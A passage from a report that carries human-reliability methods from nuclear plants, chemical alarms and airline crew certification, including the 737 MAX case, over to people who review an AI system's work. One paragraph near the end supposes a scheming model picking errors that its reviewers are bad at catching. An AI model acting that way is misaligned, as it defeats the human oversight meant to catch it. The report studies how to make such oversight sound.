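These multipliers are less exact than they look. Boring and Blackman (2007) found that the method's existing documents, including the manual, did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* to fill the gap. The numbers are best read as a structured judgement that poor training makes an error about ten times as likely, not as measurements of a particular operator.

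### When two people make the same mistake

A company that wants more credit than one reviewer can earn may add a second, but the second reviewer may miss an error partly because the first one did. Nuclear analysts usually correct for this with formulas from THERP, a method that Swain and Guttmann published in a 1983 handbook. With $N$ as the second person's ordinary chance of failure, the chance that they fail after the first person has failed is

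$$P(\text{second fails}\mid\text{first failed}) = \frac{1+kN}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is 19 for low dependence, 6 for moderate, 1 for high and 0 for complete. One way to read the formula is that the second person simply repeats the first person's error in one case out of $k+1$, and otherwise works independently. Under high dependence, that means they repeat it half the time. For two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent:

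| Dependence | Second misses, given that the first has | Both miss | Further risk reduction from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 10 times |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.45% | 6.9 times |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 2.3% | 4.4 times |
| High | 55% | 5.5% | 1.8 times |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | none |

Under high dependence, improving the second reviewer's skills adds little credit. A reviewer who almost never makes a mistake alone would still repeat about half of the first reviewer's misses, so the second reviewer can at most halve the risk. A company would then gain more from making the two reviews less alike than from further training.

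In the earlier example, the human reviewer missed about a third of the errors that the automated checker had missed, which falls between moderate and high dependence. That dependence came from a shared weakness on hard errors, whereas an analyst chooses a THERP level by judging the situation. Where a company can measure how often two safeguards miss the same errors, the measurement is better evidence than a level chosen from a table.

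Analysts disagree about what to assume when they have no measurement. THERP deals with small steps such as turning switches, and its users assume dependence unless they can justify independence. For whole tasks, Whaley and colleagues think dependence is the exception. They think it arises when a wrong idea about what is happening persists from one task to the next, so they look for conditions that let such an idea persist, including the same crew, little time between the tasks, misleading readings and no new information.

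Peer review has several of these conditions. Whaley and colleagues consider dependence likely, for example, when a checker stands over an operator's shoulder, the two know and trust each other, and the check does not use a form. Under SPAR-H's rule for such checks, analysts assume at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for any after that, unless they can give a compelling reason not to. Two code reviewers who start by reading an AI system's explanation of its own change are in a similar position, because the explanation could mislead them in the same way. The company could reduce the dependence by having one of them test the code before reading the explanation. ONR suggests comparable measures for plants, such as using different instruments or giving steps to different people.

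ONR also expects companies to look for dependence between people and machines, where operators become less reliable because they rely on automatic protection. In an AI safety case, adding a good automated checker could similarly reduce the credit the human reviewers deserve.

Even after correcting for dependence, an analyst can arrive at error probabilities too small to believe. For example, three independent reviewers who each miss 1 per cent of errors would together miss one in a million. Whaley and colleagues reject such figures by comparing them with the risk of a fatal heart attack, which is about one in a million per hour for men in their forties. If an analyst puts an operator's chance of error at one in a million, the operator's sudden death is about as likely, yet the estimate leaves it out. Many other unlikely events also matter at that scale. The suggested minimum in SPAR-H for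 a single human error probability is therefore 1 in 100,000, and Whaley and colleagues expect probabilities for responses to an accident to usually fall between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000.

Plenty of time does not remove the problem either. Operators had many hours during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania and still made mistakes. An early error can also make later recovery impossible.

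Limits on combined claims are less firm. *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis*, which the US regulator published in 2005, recommends a minimum combined probability of 1 in 100,000 for all the human errors in one accident sequence. Its authors told Whaley's team that they mainly wanted analysts to think about dependence between errors, and that a lower figure is acceptable with good grounds for independence. ONR's guide gives no figure for the limiting value. But when a claim for one or more actions falls below 1 in 100,000, inspectors may ask whether the company should have used engineered safeguards instead. They may also check that it has examined the working conditions and dependence across the whole sequence and considered reasonable ways to reduce the risk.

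### What an alarm response is worth at a chemical plant

Chemical engineers face a simpler version of the same question when they estimate how much an alarm reduces the risk of a major accident if it works only when someone responds. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the whole chain as one safety function, from the sensor that detects high pressure, through the alarm and the operator's response, to the valve the operator closes.

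A company may claim up to a tenfold risk reduction for a "highly managed" alarm, which needs more documentation, training, testing and maintenance than an ordinary one. If it claims more, the alarm and its operator become part of a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic emergency shutdowns, and the company must follow BS EN 61511, the standard for such systems. The standard allows an operator to be part of the safety function, but the company must show that the whole function, including the operator, is reliable enough.

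That is harder than finding a reliable operator, because the equipment can fail too. Suppose the sensor and alarm fail 1 per cent of the time and the valve 2 per cent. With an operator who fails one time in ten, the whole chain fails almost 13 per cent of the time, only an eightfold reduction. For a twentyfold reduction, the operator could fail only about 2 per cent of the time. SPAR-H was not designed for chemical plants, but on its figures an operator with nominal training would give roughly a 25-fold reduction for the whole chain, and a poorly trained one less than eightfold.

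HSE does not set a figure for how much credit to give the operator. It regards techniques for estimating human reliability as work for experts and "subject to user error", and its guidance does not cover them. This helps explain why some practitioners give an alarm response no credit and others claim more than tenfold. Under the HSE laboratory's criteria, a shared sensor or a busy operator is enough reason to give none. Engineers who claim more than the usual tenfold rely on a detailed analysis of the task, and an inspector's decision to accept the claim depends on how far they trust that analysis.

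The payment company claimed a tenfold reduction, which is exactly at the limit. Its reviewers missed 6 per cent of the seeded errors in March, which would justify a nearly seventeenfold reduction if live work were the same. To claim more than tenfold in the chemical industry, the company would have had to treat the reviewers, the software that shows them each change and the mechanism that blocks a release as a single safety system, and prove that all of it works.

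### How plants keep competence current

An error probability that depends on training is valid only while the training remains valid. In *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022), ONR expects companies to assess people after training, because a course may be badly designed or a person may not suit the job. The assessor should preferably be someone who did not teach them. ONR also expects companies to limit people to the tasks they have shown they can do. For example, an engineer might work on most of a plant's instruments but not on the circuits that shut it down.

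ONR also expects companies to keep reassessing people for as long as they stay in the job, because people forget procedures they seldom use, pick up bad habits and short-cuts, and may come back from a long absence to find that the plant has changed. The guide leaves the company to choose the interval for each task. The company should justify its choice, considering how much safety depends on the task, how rarely people do it, how quickly they are likely to lose the skill, and what has gone wrong at its own and other plants. For a rare task, it may make sense to train people just before they do it. Some outside standards give numbers. For instance, the association of Western European nuclear regulators expects control room operators to spend at least five days a year on a simulator.

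ONR checks whether a company has good arrangements for examining and authorising its reactor operators. Unlike some regulators, it does not examine or authorise them itself, but it can require a company to remove someone from a formally authorised role if it considers that person unfit.

The US system is more prescriptive. Under federal rules as of 2025, each operator at a nuclear power plant holds a personal licence from the regulator. To keep it active, 10 CFR 55.53 requires the operator to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in that role every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under the direction of a licensed operator, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures, before returning to the job alone. Airline pilots face similar rules on recent experience.

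Recent shifts show that an operator knows the plant in its current state, but almost all of those shifts involve no emergency. 10 CFR 55.59 therefore adds a requalification programme with cycles of no more than two years. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination each cycle and an operating test every year. If they don't, the regulator may require more training before they return to licensed duties. An AI company could easily count the hours its reviewers spend approving changes, but that would correspond only to the shift requirement. It would also need an equivalent of the operating test that includes serious errors reviewers seldom see in ordinary work.

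Regular tests can support the assumption that an operator's training is still adequate, and can reveal operators whose training plainly is not, but passing them does not prove the error probability in the safety case. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, an operator would have to handle about 300 simulated emergencies without failure, far more than any annual test includes.

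ONR considers it good practice to maintain an operator schedule, a list of every human action the safety case relies on. Each entry identifies the safety function the action supports, the accidents in which it matters, the equipment it needs, and the document containing the supporting analysis, with a date for reviewing it. To connect the safety case to the training programme, a company may also record who performs the action, where the instructions are, what training covers it and how often people need a refresher. If someone proposes changing the equipment or staffing, the schedule shows which claims the change could affect.

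An entry for the payment company's reviewers would have listed six people, one version of the AI system and the number of changes a day. The two departures, the software updates and the doubled queue would each have been a reason to reopen the claim before November. ONR asks for the same check when a company reorganises, and wants the company's managers to know that many small changes can add up to what it calls "organisational drift".

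### Do the old error rates hold for computer screens?

Many of the established methods come from a time when operators worked with dials and switches. In 2010, when the regulator that later became ONR was assessing two new reactor designs, it compared THERP, SPAR-H and a third method with published data on errors at computer interfaces. The methods' error rates were about ten times too low. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), written for ONR by the engineering consultancy Frazer Nash, recounts this comparison and reviews later evidence.

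A tenfold correction would raise SPAR-H's failure rate for an operator with nominal training from 1 in 91 to about 1 in 9, which is roughly what the chemical industry usually assumes. But the data were sparse and partly contradictory. Whole operations, such as restarting a warm reactor, appeared about ten times more reliable than single actions like clicking an icon, even though each operation contains many such actions. This may be because people notice and correct their slips along the way.

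Liu and Li tested students on a simplified reactor simulator in 2014 and also found SPAR-H too optimistic. The students' error rates are weak evidence about professional operators, but the relative effects of training and stress agreed with SPAR-H's multipliers. This suggests that SPAR-H might be more useful for comparing good and bad training than for predicting how often anyone will fail. In a later study of 69 plant operators, Liu and Li found that digital control rooms seemed more complex to work in than conventional ones.

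Massaiu and Fernandes, at the Halden research project in Norway, found less reason for concern in 2017. They had 16 licensed US operators answer 36 questions about the state of a simulated plant, using either conventional panels or digital displays. The type of question affected the error rate more than the type of display, and the difference in errors between the displays was not statistically significant. The operators were about 20 per cent slower with the digital displays. With so few operators, the study could have missed a real difference, and it did not test operating controls or moving between screens. Frazer Nash adds that Halden has designed such displays with human factors experts since 1972, so its displays are probably better than most.

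In another experiment in the review, Zhao and colleagues gave 60 people with engineering backgrounds between 0.8 and 1.6 times the standard time to follow computerised emergency procedures. Average error rates ranged from about 60 per cent under the most time pressure to about 10 per cent under the least. Frazer Nash concludes that safety cases should allow much more time than people need in timed trials. The same would apply to a code reviewer whose employer sets a quota based on speed in a quiet test session. ONR also warns about curves that convert the time available directly into an error probability, because at least two have turned out to be invalid.

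The analysts also introduce error. Frazer Nash cites research in which analysts' ratings of performance shaping factors did not match the conditions operators faced, and it doubts that anyone can reduce a complicated computer interface to a few ratings by judgement alone. It found no generally agreed method for quantifying errors at such interfaces.

Its answer is that the claim has to depend much more on qualitative analysis. A company should show that its designers looked systematically for ways people could misread or misuse the system and removed as many as they reasonably could. This fits ONR's approach, in which the number comes last and is based on the task analysis. Qualitative analysis is good for deciding whether an action is feasible and how to make it safer. But if the safety case depends on people stopping nine errors in ten, a thorough task analysis can make that figure plausible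 without showing that they achieve it.

The company then has to assume a pessimistic figure, test whether the safety case still holds with a worse one, or measure the real one. Nuclear plants can seldom measure it directly, because real emergencies are rare and realistic simulations are expensive. People who review an AI system's everyday output see so many items that a company can plant errors among them and count how many the reviewers miss. But the company has much the same difficulty as a nuclear plant in measuring how often reviewers miss the rare, subtle errors that could cause a catastrophe.

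## How does aviation certify crews, and how do aircraft safety assessments rely on them?

Airlines, like nuclear plants, see few real emergencies, so their pilots train in simulators, where they regularly handle engine failures that most of them will never meet in the air. When a manufacturer assesses the safety of a new aircraft, before any airline pilot has flown it, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will recognise certain failures and respond correctly. Boeing made this assumption about the 737 MAX, and it was wrong.

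### From licence to regular flying

A new first officer (co-pilot) at a US airline needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, a written examination and a flight test. To fly a particular type of airliner, the pilot also needs a type rating, which involves training and a test on that type, usually in a simulator. For example, a pilot rated on the Airbus A320 needs another rating to fly a Boeing 737.

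The pilot then starts carrying passengers under the supervision of a check pilot, whose job is to assess other pilots. On a jet this normally lasts 25 hours. After that, at least one of the two pilots on a flight must have 75 hours of airline flying on the type, so airlines may not pair two newcomers. This limits dependence between the pilots' errors, since two people who are new to an aircraft are likely to misunderstand it in the same ways. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, can make an exception for an airline introducing a type it has never flown, because at first none of its pilots have the hours.

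Captains return to the simulator about every six months for a check or further training. Once a year, a check pilot also observes them on an ordinary flight. Under 14 CFR 121.439, pilots may serve on an aircraft type only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it within the past 90 days. Takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator count, according to eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, the US government's online text of the rule as of July 2026.

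Pilots who miss the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limit the airline is allowed to use. The check pilot may add other manoeuvres and must certify that the pilot is proficient. Relief pilots on long international flights often go through this in a simulator, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

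A pilot can stay current with three routine landings, but one who has lapsed must handle an emergency in front of an assessor to become current again. The FAA uses the landing count to decide who needs retesting, and relies on the simulator checks for evidence of skill.

### From set manoeuvres to measured competencies

Traditional simulator checks repeat a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as handling an engine failure on takeoff and landing on one engine. Pilots know roughly what is coming and can rehearse it, so a pass is weak evidence of how they would handle an unexpected problem. Regulators now allow two alternatives.

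The International Civil Aviation Organization described evidence-based training in a 2013 manual, and the EU added it to its rules in 2020. Training designers choose topics using accident reports, incident reports and flight recorder data that show which situations cause trouble on each generation of aircraft. In the simulator, the crew first flies a realistic flight in which something goes wrong. An instructor grades them on competencies such as manual control, use of automation, decision-making and workload management. The crew then practises set manoeuvres and works through further scenarios aimed at its weaknesses. The airline also has to check that different instructors give similar grades for the same performance.

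The US alternative is the Advanced Qualification Program, which airlines have been able to join voluntarily since 1990. An airline lists the tasks its crews perform, sets a standard for each, and designs its own training and tests around them with the FAA's approval. It collects the results and shares them with the FAA without pilots' names. Pilots returning for training also perform some manoeuvres before they get to practise. These "first look" results show how much skill pilots have kept since their last session, and if the results get worse, the interval between sessions is probably too long. The UK nuclear regulator expects companies to justify their retraining intervals, and first-look testing is a practical way to do so.

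Neither programme produces a human error probability, and the annual tests of reactor operators don't either. An instructor's grade is a judgement of how someone performed in scenarios that the airline chose.

### Manual flying that nobody counted

A pilot can meet the recency rule while leaving most of each flight to the autopilot. In 2013 the FAA issued an alert that cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more flying by hand in normal operations and training. The FAA reasoned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual flying skills, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). A joint government and industry working group made a similar recommendation later that year. Simulator studies of pilots give some support to the concern about manual flying skills.

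In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General audited the FAA's response. According to the audit, the FAA had no way of making sure that pilots kept up their manual flying skills once airlines had trained them to work with automation. The FAA was also not well equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Three years after giving its advice, it therefore could not tell whether the advice had changed anything, though the audit did not show that pilots had lost the skill. A company that tells code reviewers to do some work without the automated checker would have the same problem if it did not log how much work they did that way.

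### What a manufacturer must show before relying on the crew

The main US rule on aircraft system failures is 14 CFR 25.1309, which FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended. The manufacturer rates the effects of each possible failure, and the levels that affect safety are "minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The worse the rating, the rarer the failure must be. Catastrophic failures should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one. A quick response from the crew can make a failure's effects much milder, so if the manufacturer assumes the crew will respond quickly, the failure can get a lower rating and the equipment can meet less strict requirements.

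FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance on complying with the rule, describes what a manufacturer should verify before relying on such a response. The system must give the indication the crew is supposed to notice, regardless of the cause of the failure or the phase of flight. The crew must recognise it, and there must be a reasonable expectation that they will complete the action correctly and in time.

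Several conditions limit the assumption further. The action must be in the flight manual, and it must not require exceptional skill or strength, create excessive workload, or disrupt the crew's other safety tasks. A warning of an urgent failure must come while the crew can still prevent the disaster. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and in complex situations may need simulator or flight tests to confirm their judgment. It should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. The FAA adds that crew action should not substitute for appropriate system design.

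A companion rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, covers the equipment that crews use. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously enough for them to do their tasks, and it must let them intervene where appropriate. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors a manufacturer can reasonably expect them to make. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own versions of both rules, with similar guidance.

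The FAA says that estimating how often the crew fails, as nuclear analysts would, is "not currently considered feasible". Instead, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will carry out the corrective action satisfactorily if they can recognise a system failure and their workload is not excessive. Under EASA's corresponding guidance, AMC 25.1309, the analyst may take the probability of that action as one.

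Assuming that crews always respond correctly can greatly understate the risk of a crash. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the crew responds correctly. If the crew always does, the fault never causes a crash. If crews fail as often as SPAR-H's operator with nominal training, 1 time in 91, the fault causes a crash about every nine million flight hours, over a hundred times more often than the target for catastrophic failures. To meet that target, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 faults.

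A yes-or-no judgement avoids false precision, and a manufacturer that cannot show that ordinary crews will cope has to change the task or the system. But an easy action gets the same full credit as one that only just passes. The whole argument then depends on how well the manufacturer tested the crew's response.

### How the assumption failed on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS acted if either of two sensors showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, so one faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading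 persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Pilots could also disconnect the stabiliser's motor with a pair of cutout switches.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes how Boeing expected pilots to respond if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing assumed they would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column. If the nose-down movements continued, Boeing expected pilots to treat them as a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which included using the cutout switches. Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Boeing rated the hazard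 of mistaken MCAS activation as "major", two levels below catastrophic.

Boeing had tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator. The test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the faulty sensor reading that could cause MCAS to do so. In flight, the same reading set off other warnings:

| What the pilots met | Boeing's simulator test | The two accident flights |
|---|---|---|
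| Trim wheel turning, nose dropping, heavier control column | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |
| Master Caution alert | No | Ethiopian Airlines flight only |

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018. After several nose-down movements, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched the motor off again. The crew landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. A different crew countered each movement, but only partly countered the last few. All 189 people on board died.

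Nine days later, the FAA described the symptoms in an emergency directive and told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same kind of fault. They discussed the switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered brief electric trim inputs, consistent with the motor being back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

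The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions, including on the flight that landed safely. These flights can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because investigators looked at them after two had crashed. But they show that crews' recognition of the problem depended on what else was happening in the cockpit, which the test had left out. The Ethiopian flight also shows that identifying the right procedure may not be enough if the crew starts it too late.

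In Assurance 2.0's terms, Boeing had evidence for a measured claim that pilots in a simulator could handle a moving stabiliser, but lacked adequate evidence for the broader claim that airline crews would handle MCAS failures. Boeing could have found this gap in 2016, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds and repeated the pilot evaluation, but it kept the same hazard rating.

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB chairman, stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. It therefore leaves open how much difference better training might have made, but it does show that Boeing and the FAA relied on a response they had not tested in realistic conditions.

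### What has changed since

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first was to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts a failure could produce, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The next two were to have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners and to notify foreign regulators. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, then build them into its rules and guidance. The last two recommendations were to set standards for systems that help pilots find the most urgent problem among many alerts, and then to require such systems.

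Boeing's fix made safety depend less on the crew. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each high reading. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots flew the aircraft again.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements the Act's instruction that manufacturers clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times. The Act also set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify new airliners without a modern crew alerting system. Congress later exempted the remaining versions of the 737 MAX, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) includes a new task to bring alerting systems on large aircraft already in service as close as possible to the current standard.

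The manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) reviewed the human factors recommendations that followed the crashes and identified twelve topics, including assumptions about crews, response times and the choice of representative test pilots. GAMA (2024) then published a procedure for predicting crew errors, in which analysts state their assumptions, break down the crew's tasks and look for errors the crew could make in them.

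There is still disagreement about whether crew error can be quantified. The NTSB thought in 2019 that more rigorous, validated methods for assessing pilots' responses probably already existed. Five years later, the FAA still did not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. Manufacturers now have to examine the crew's response more carefully, but if it passes, they may still assume the crew will carry it out.

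### Can one pilot be as safe as two?

Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone, which would reduce the number of pilots each flight needs. EASA requires any such arrangement to be at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls, which is the current rule for all jet airliners. It commissioned a study of whether anyone could show that the arrangement meets this requirement.

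For their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on published research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Much of their work went into identifying what the second pilot does, including things that aren't in any procedure.

A second pilot can notice when the other is ill. In a simulation study cited by Rutten and colleagues, this took about 90 seconds on average. A pilot can spot sweating, closing eyes or illogical actions in a colleague, and ask questions. The sensors Rutten and colleagues examined were not accurate enough to match this, and software that looks for strange control inputs could miss an incapacitated pilot during a long cruise when nobody needs to touch the controls.

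The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error was discovered only when the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Automation could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found nothing that could replace another pilot's judgement in all relevant situations.

A second pilot woken from sleep can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes, so waking them does not immediately restore the safeguard. The experimental procedure barred the resting pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes after waking. Most participants in the failure experiments had trouble following it, and some thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay uninvolved during an emergency. A safety case should give little credit to a rule that people are unlikely to follow when it is needed.

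Not all the results counted against flying alone. In a test with an engine fire, crews performed no worse when one pilot had recently been asleep. But that pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few pilots took part. The manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of some planned support systems, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. The study therefore did not prove that flying with one pilot would be less safe, but under EASA's standard the missing evidence counted against removing the second pilot.

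EASA accepted that reduced-crew flights could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two-pilot flights with current cockpits. It decided to focus on "smart cockpit" technology, such as pilot alertness monitoring, and to first gather data on it from normal two-pilot flights. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that the agency had postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030. Two pilots therefore remain the rule in 2026.

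In September 2026, the FAA moved in the same direction for some smaller jets, ending a 40-year-old exemption that had allowed a single pilot to fly certain Cessna Citations. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The FAA cited safety concerns and widespread noncompliance in training and operations, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citations*. Pilots' and operators' groups have questioned the decision and asked for the data behind it, according to *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026). The case shows that a regulator can withdraw credit for a person's skill decades after granting it.

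### What carries over to people who oversee AI

Much of the certification process would suit AI overseers. A company could authorise reviewers for a particular system, supervise their first weeks, avoid pairing two newcomers, and retest anyone who has been away. It could run a "first look" test before each refresher course and check that its assessors agree with one another. Before replacing a second reviewer with software, it could list everything that reviewer does and show that the new arrangement is at least as safe.

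The lesson of the 737 MAX applies to trials with seeded errors. The payment company's trial would resemble Boeing's if the company planted errors in otherwise ordinary code and gave reviewers time to study them. A realistic trial would include the conditions of live use, where a harmful change may come with a confident explanation, passing tests and several unrelated warnings while forty other changes wait in the queue.

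Aviation's standardisation is harder to imitate. Thousands of pilots fly nearly identical airliners, so airlines and regulators can pool their experience. The payment company has a handful of reviewers working on software that nobody else uses. But many companies use the same AI models and could share records of the errors each version tends to make.

Realistic simulation may be easier to build for AI overseers than for pilots. A flight simulator has to imitate an aircraft, whereas a company can test reviewers on real past work with the same screens and tools. Simulating a night-time takeover of a failing payment system would take more effort. Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification'* describes EASA's current overhaul of its simulator rules, which matches the capability of the device to the training task. AI companies could take the same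 approach.

Testing people on known failures is the part of aviation's approach that carries over least well to AI oversight. Pilots can practise engine failures because engineers know how engines fail, and an engine does not behave differently when an examiner is watching. An AI system can make kinds of errors that nobody has thought to plant in a test, and a scheming model might choose errors that its reviewers are bad at finding. A good score on regular tests would still be evidence that reviewers catch ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they catch deliberate ones.

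Aircraft also change slowly. When a manufacturer modifies an airliner, regulators decide how much extra training its pilots need, and a type rating can stay useful for decades. An AI developer may release several versions of a model in a year. After a major update, all the reviewers are like an airline's first crews on a new type, because none of them can be paired with an experienced colleague. The developer could classify updates by how much retraining they require, and keep the old version in use until enough reviewers have passed a test on the new one.

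## Can trained people stay vigilant while an AI works well?

A reviewer who passes the test on a new version of an AI system then has to watch that version for months, usually without seeing a serious error. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. They have found that attention declines during a long watch, that people overlook rare problems, and that they check a machine less once it has proved reliable. The last two effects get worse as the AI improves, so a detection rate measured on an older, less reliable version may overstate the share of errors that reviewers will catch in the new one.

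### Attention declines during a watch

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a test in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report its occasional double steps. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that the test lasted more than two hours and that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive that long without mistakes. Psychologists call the rise in misses over time the vigilance decrement. In a study cited in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, detection fell by 15 per cent within 30 minutes on a monotonous task.

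A newer experiment, described in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, separates the effect of time from the effect of having little to do. People watched for targets in blocks of 110 seconds, and the experimenters varied how often the targets came:

| Condition | Targets per block | Missed in the first block | Missed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 16 | 29% | about 17% |
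| Monitoring | 2 | 40% | up to 76% |

Although the blocks were equally long, people got better at the task when targets were frequent and worse when they were rare. The 76 per cent is a rough figure because a monitoring block had only two targets. But response times also lengthened in the monitoring condition and shortened in the active one.

According to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Medline indexes 608 studies on the decline in vigilance over time, but only four studies have looked for it in real work. One, a brief report with few details, found a decline after 30 minutes among radar operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. Another mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 operators. A safety case therefore can't assume a standard drop in performance for each hour on watch.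 A company that wants its safety case to count continuous human monitoring should measure how well its monitors detect problems at different points in a shift.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Each jump of Mackworth's pointer could be seen only once, whereas a code reviewer can look at a change for as long as the queue allows. Screening images for cancer or weapons is closer to code review, because the image stays on the screen until the screener has finished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

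People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a mock baggage-screening experiment cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50 to 1 per cent raised the miss rate fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates in the field as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. Rarity is probably not the only cause of those figures.

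People who seldom find anything become less willing to report a threat, decide sooner that there is none, and look at fewer objects before deciding, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Signal detection theory explains the first of these changes. Suppose each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. For safe items the impression varies around 0, for harmful ones around $d$, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer raises an alarm when the impression exceeds a cut-off $k$. If a fraction $p$ of items is harmful, and a miss costs as much as a false alarm, the reviewer makes the fewest errors with

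$$k = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If $d = 2$ and half the items are harmful, the best cut-off is 1 and the reviewer misses 16 per cent of the harmful ones. If only one in a hundred is harmful, the best cut-off rises to about 3.3 and the reviewer misses 90 per cent of the harmful ones, with no loss of skill. Real people shift less than this, as the fourfold rise suggests. The best cut-off returns to 1 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A company therefore has to show reviewers, by how it treats them, that it would rather have many false alarms than one miss.

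The payment company's March trial is open to this objection. If its reviewers see 10,000 changes a year, the two harmful ones that get past the checker make up 0.02 per cent, far less than the share of cancers in breast screening. The reviewers missed 6 per cent of the seeded errors, which were presumably much more common than that. If rarity raised their miss rate fourfold, as in the baggage experiment, they would miss 24 per cent in live use, and the risk reduction credited to them would fall from seventeenfold to about fourfold. Nobody knows the right multiplier for code review, but it would be surprising if rarity had no effect.

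### Reliable machines get less checking

When a machine does the first check, people also adjust how closely they watch it. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed this in 1993 with a computer simulation. People had several tasks to do at once, and an automatic system that occasionally failed took over one of them. They missed more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They detected its failures well when watching it was their only task.

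*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, summarises research on automation complacency. The investigators write that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The rarer a system's failures, the worse people are at detecting them. Researchers have found this complacency in air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship.

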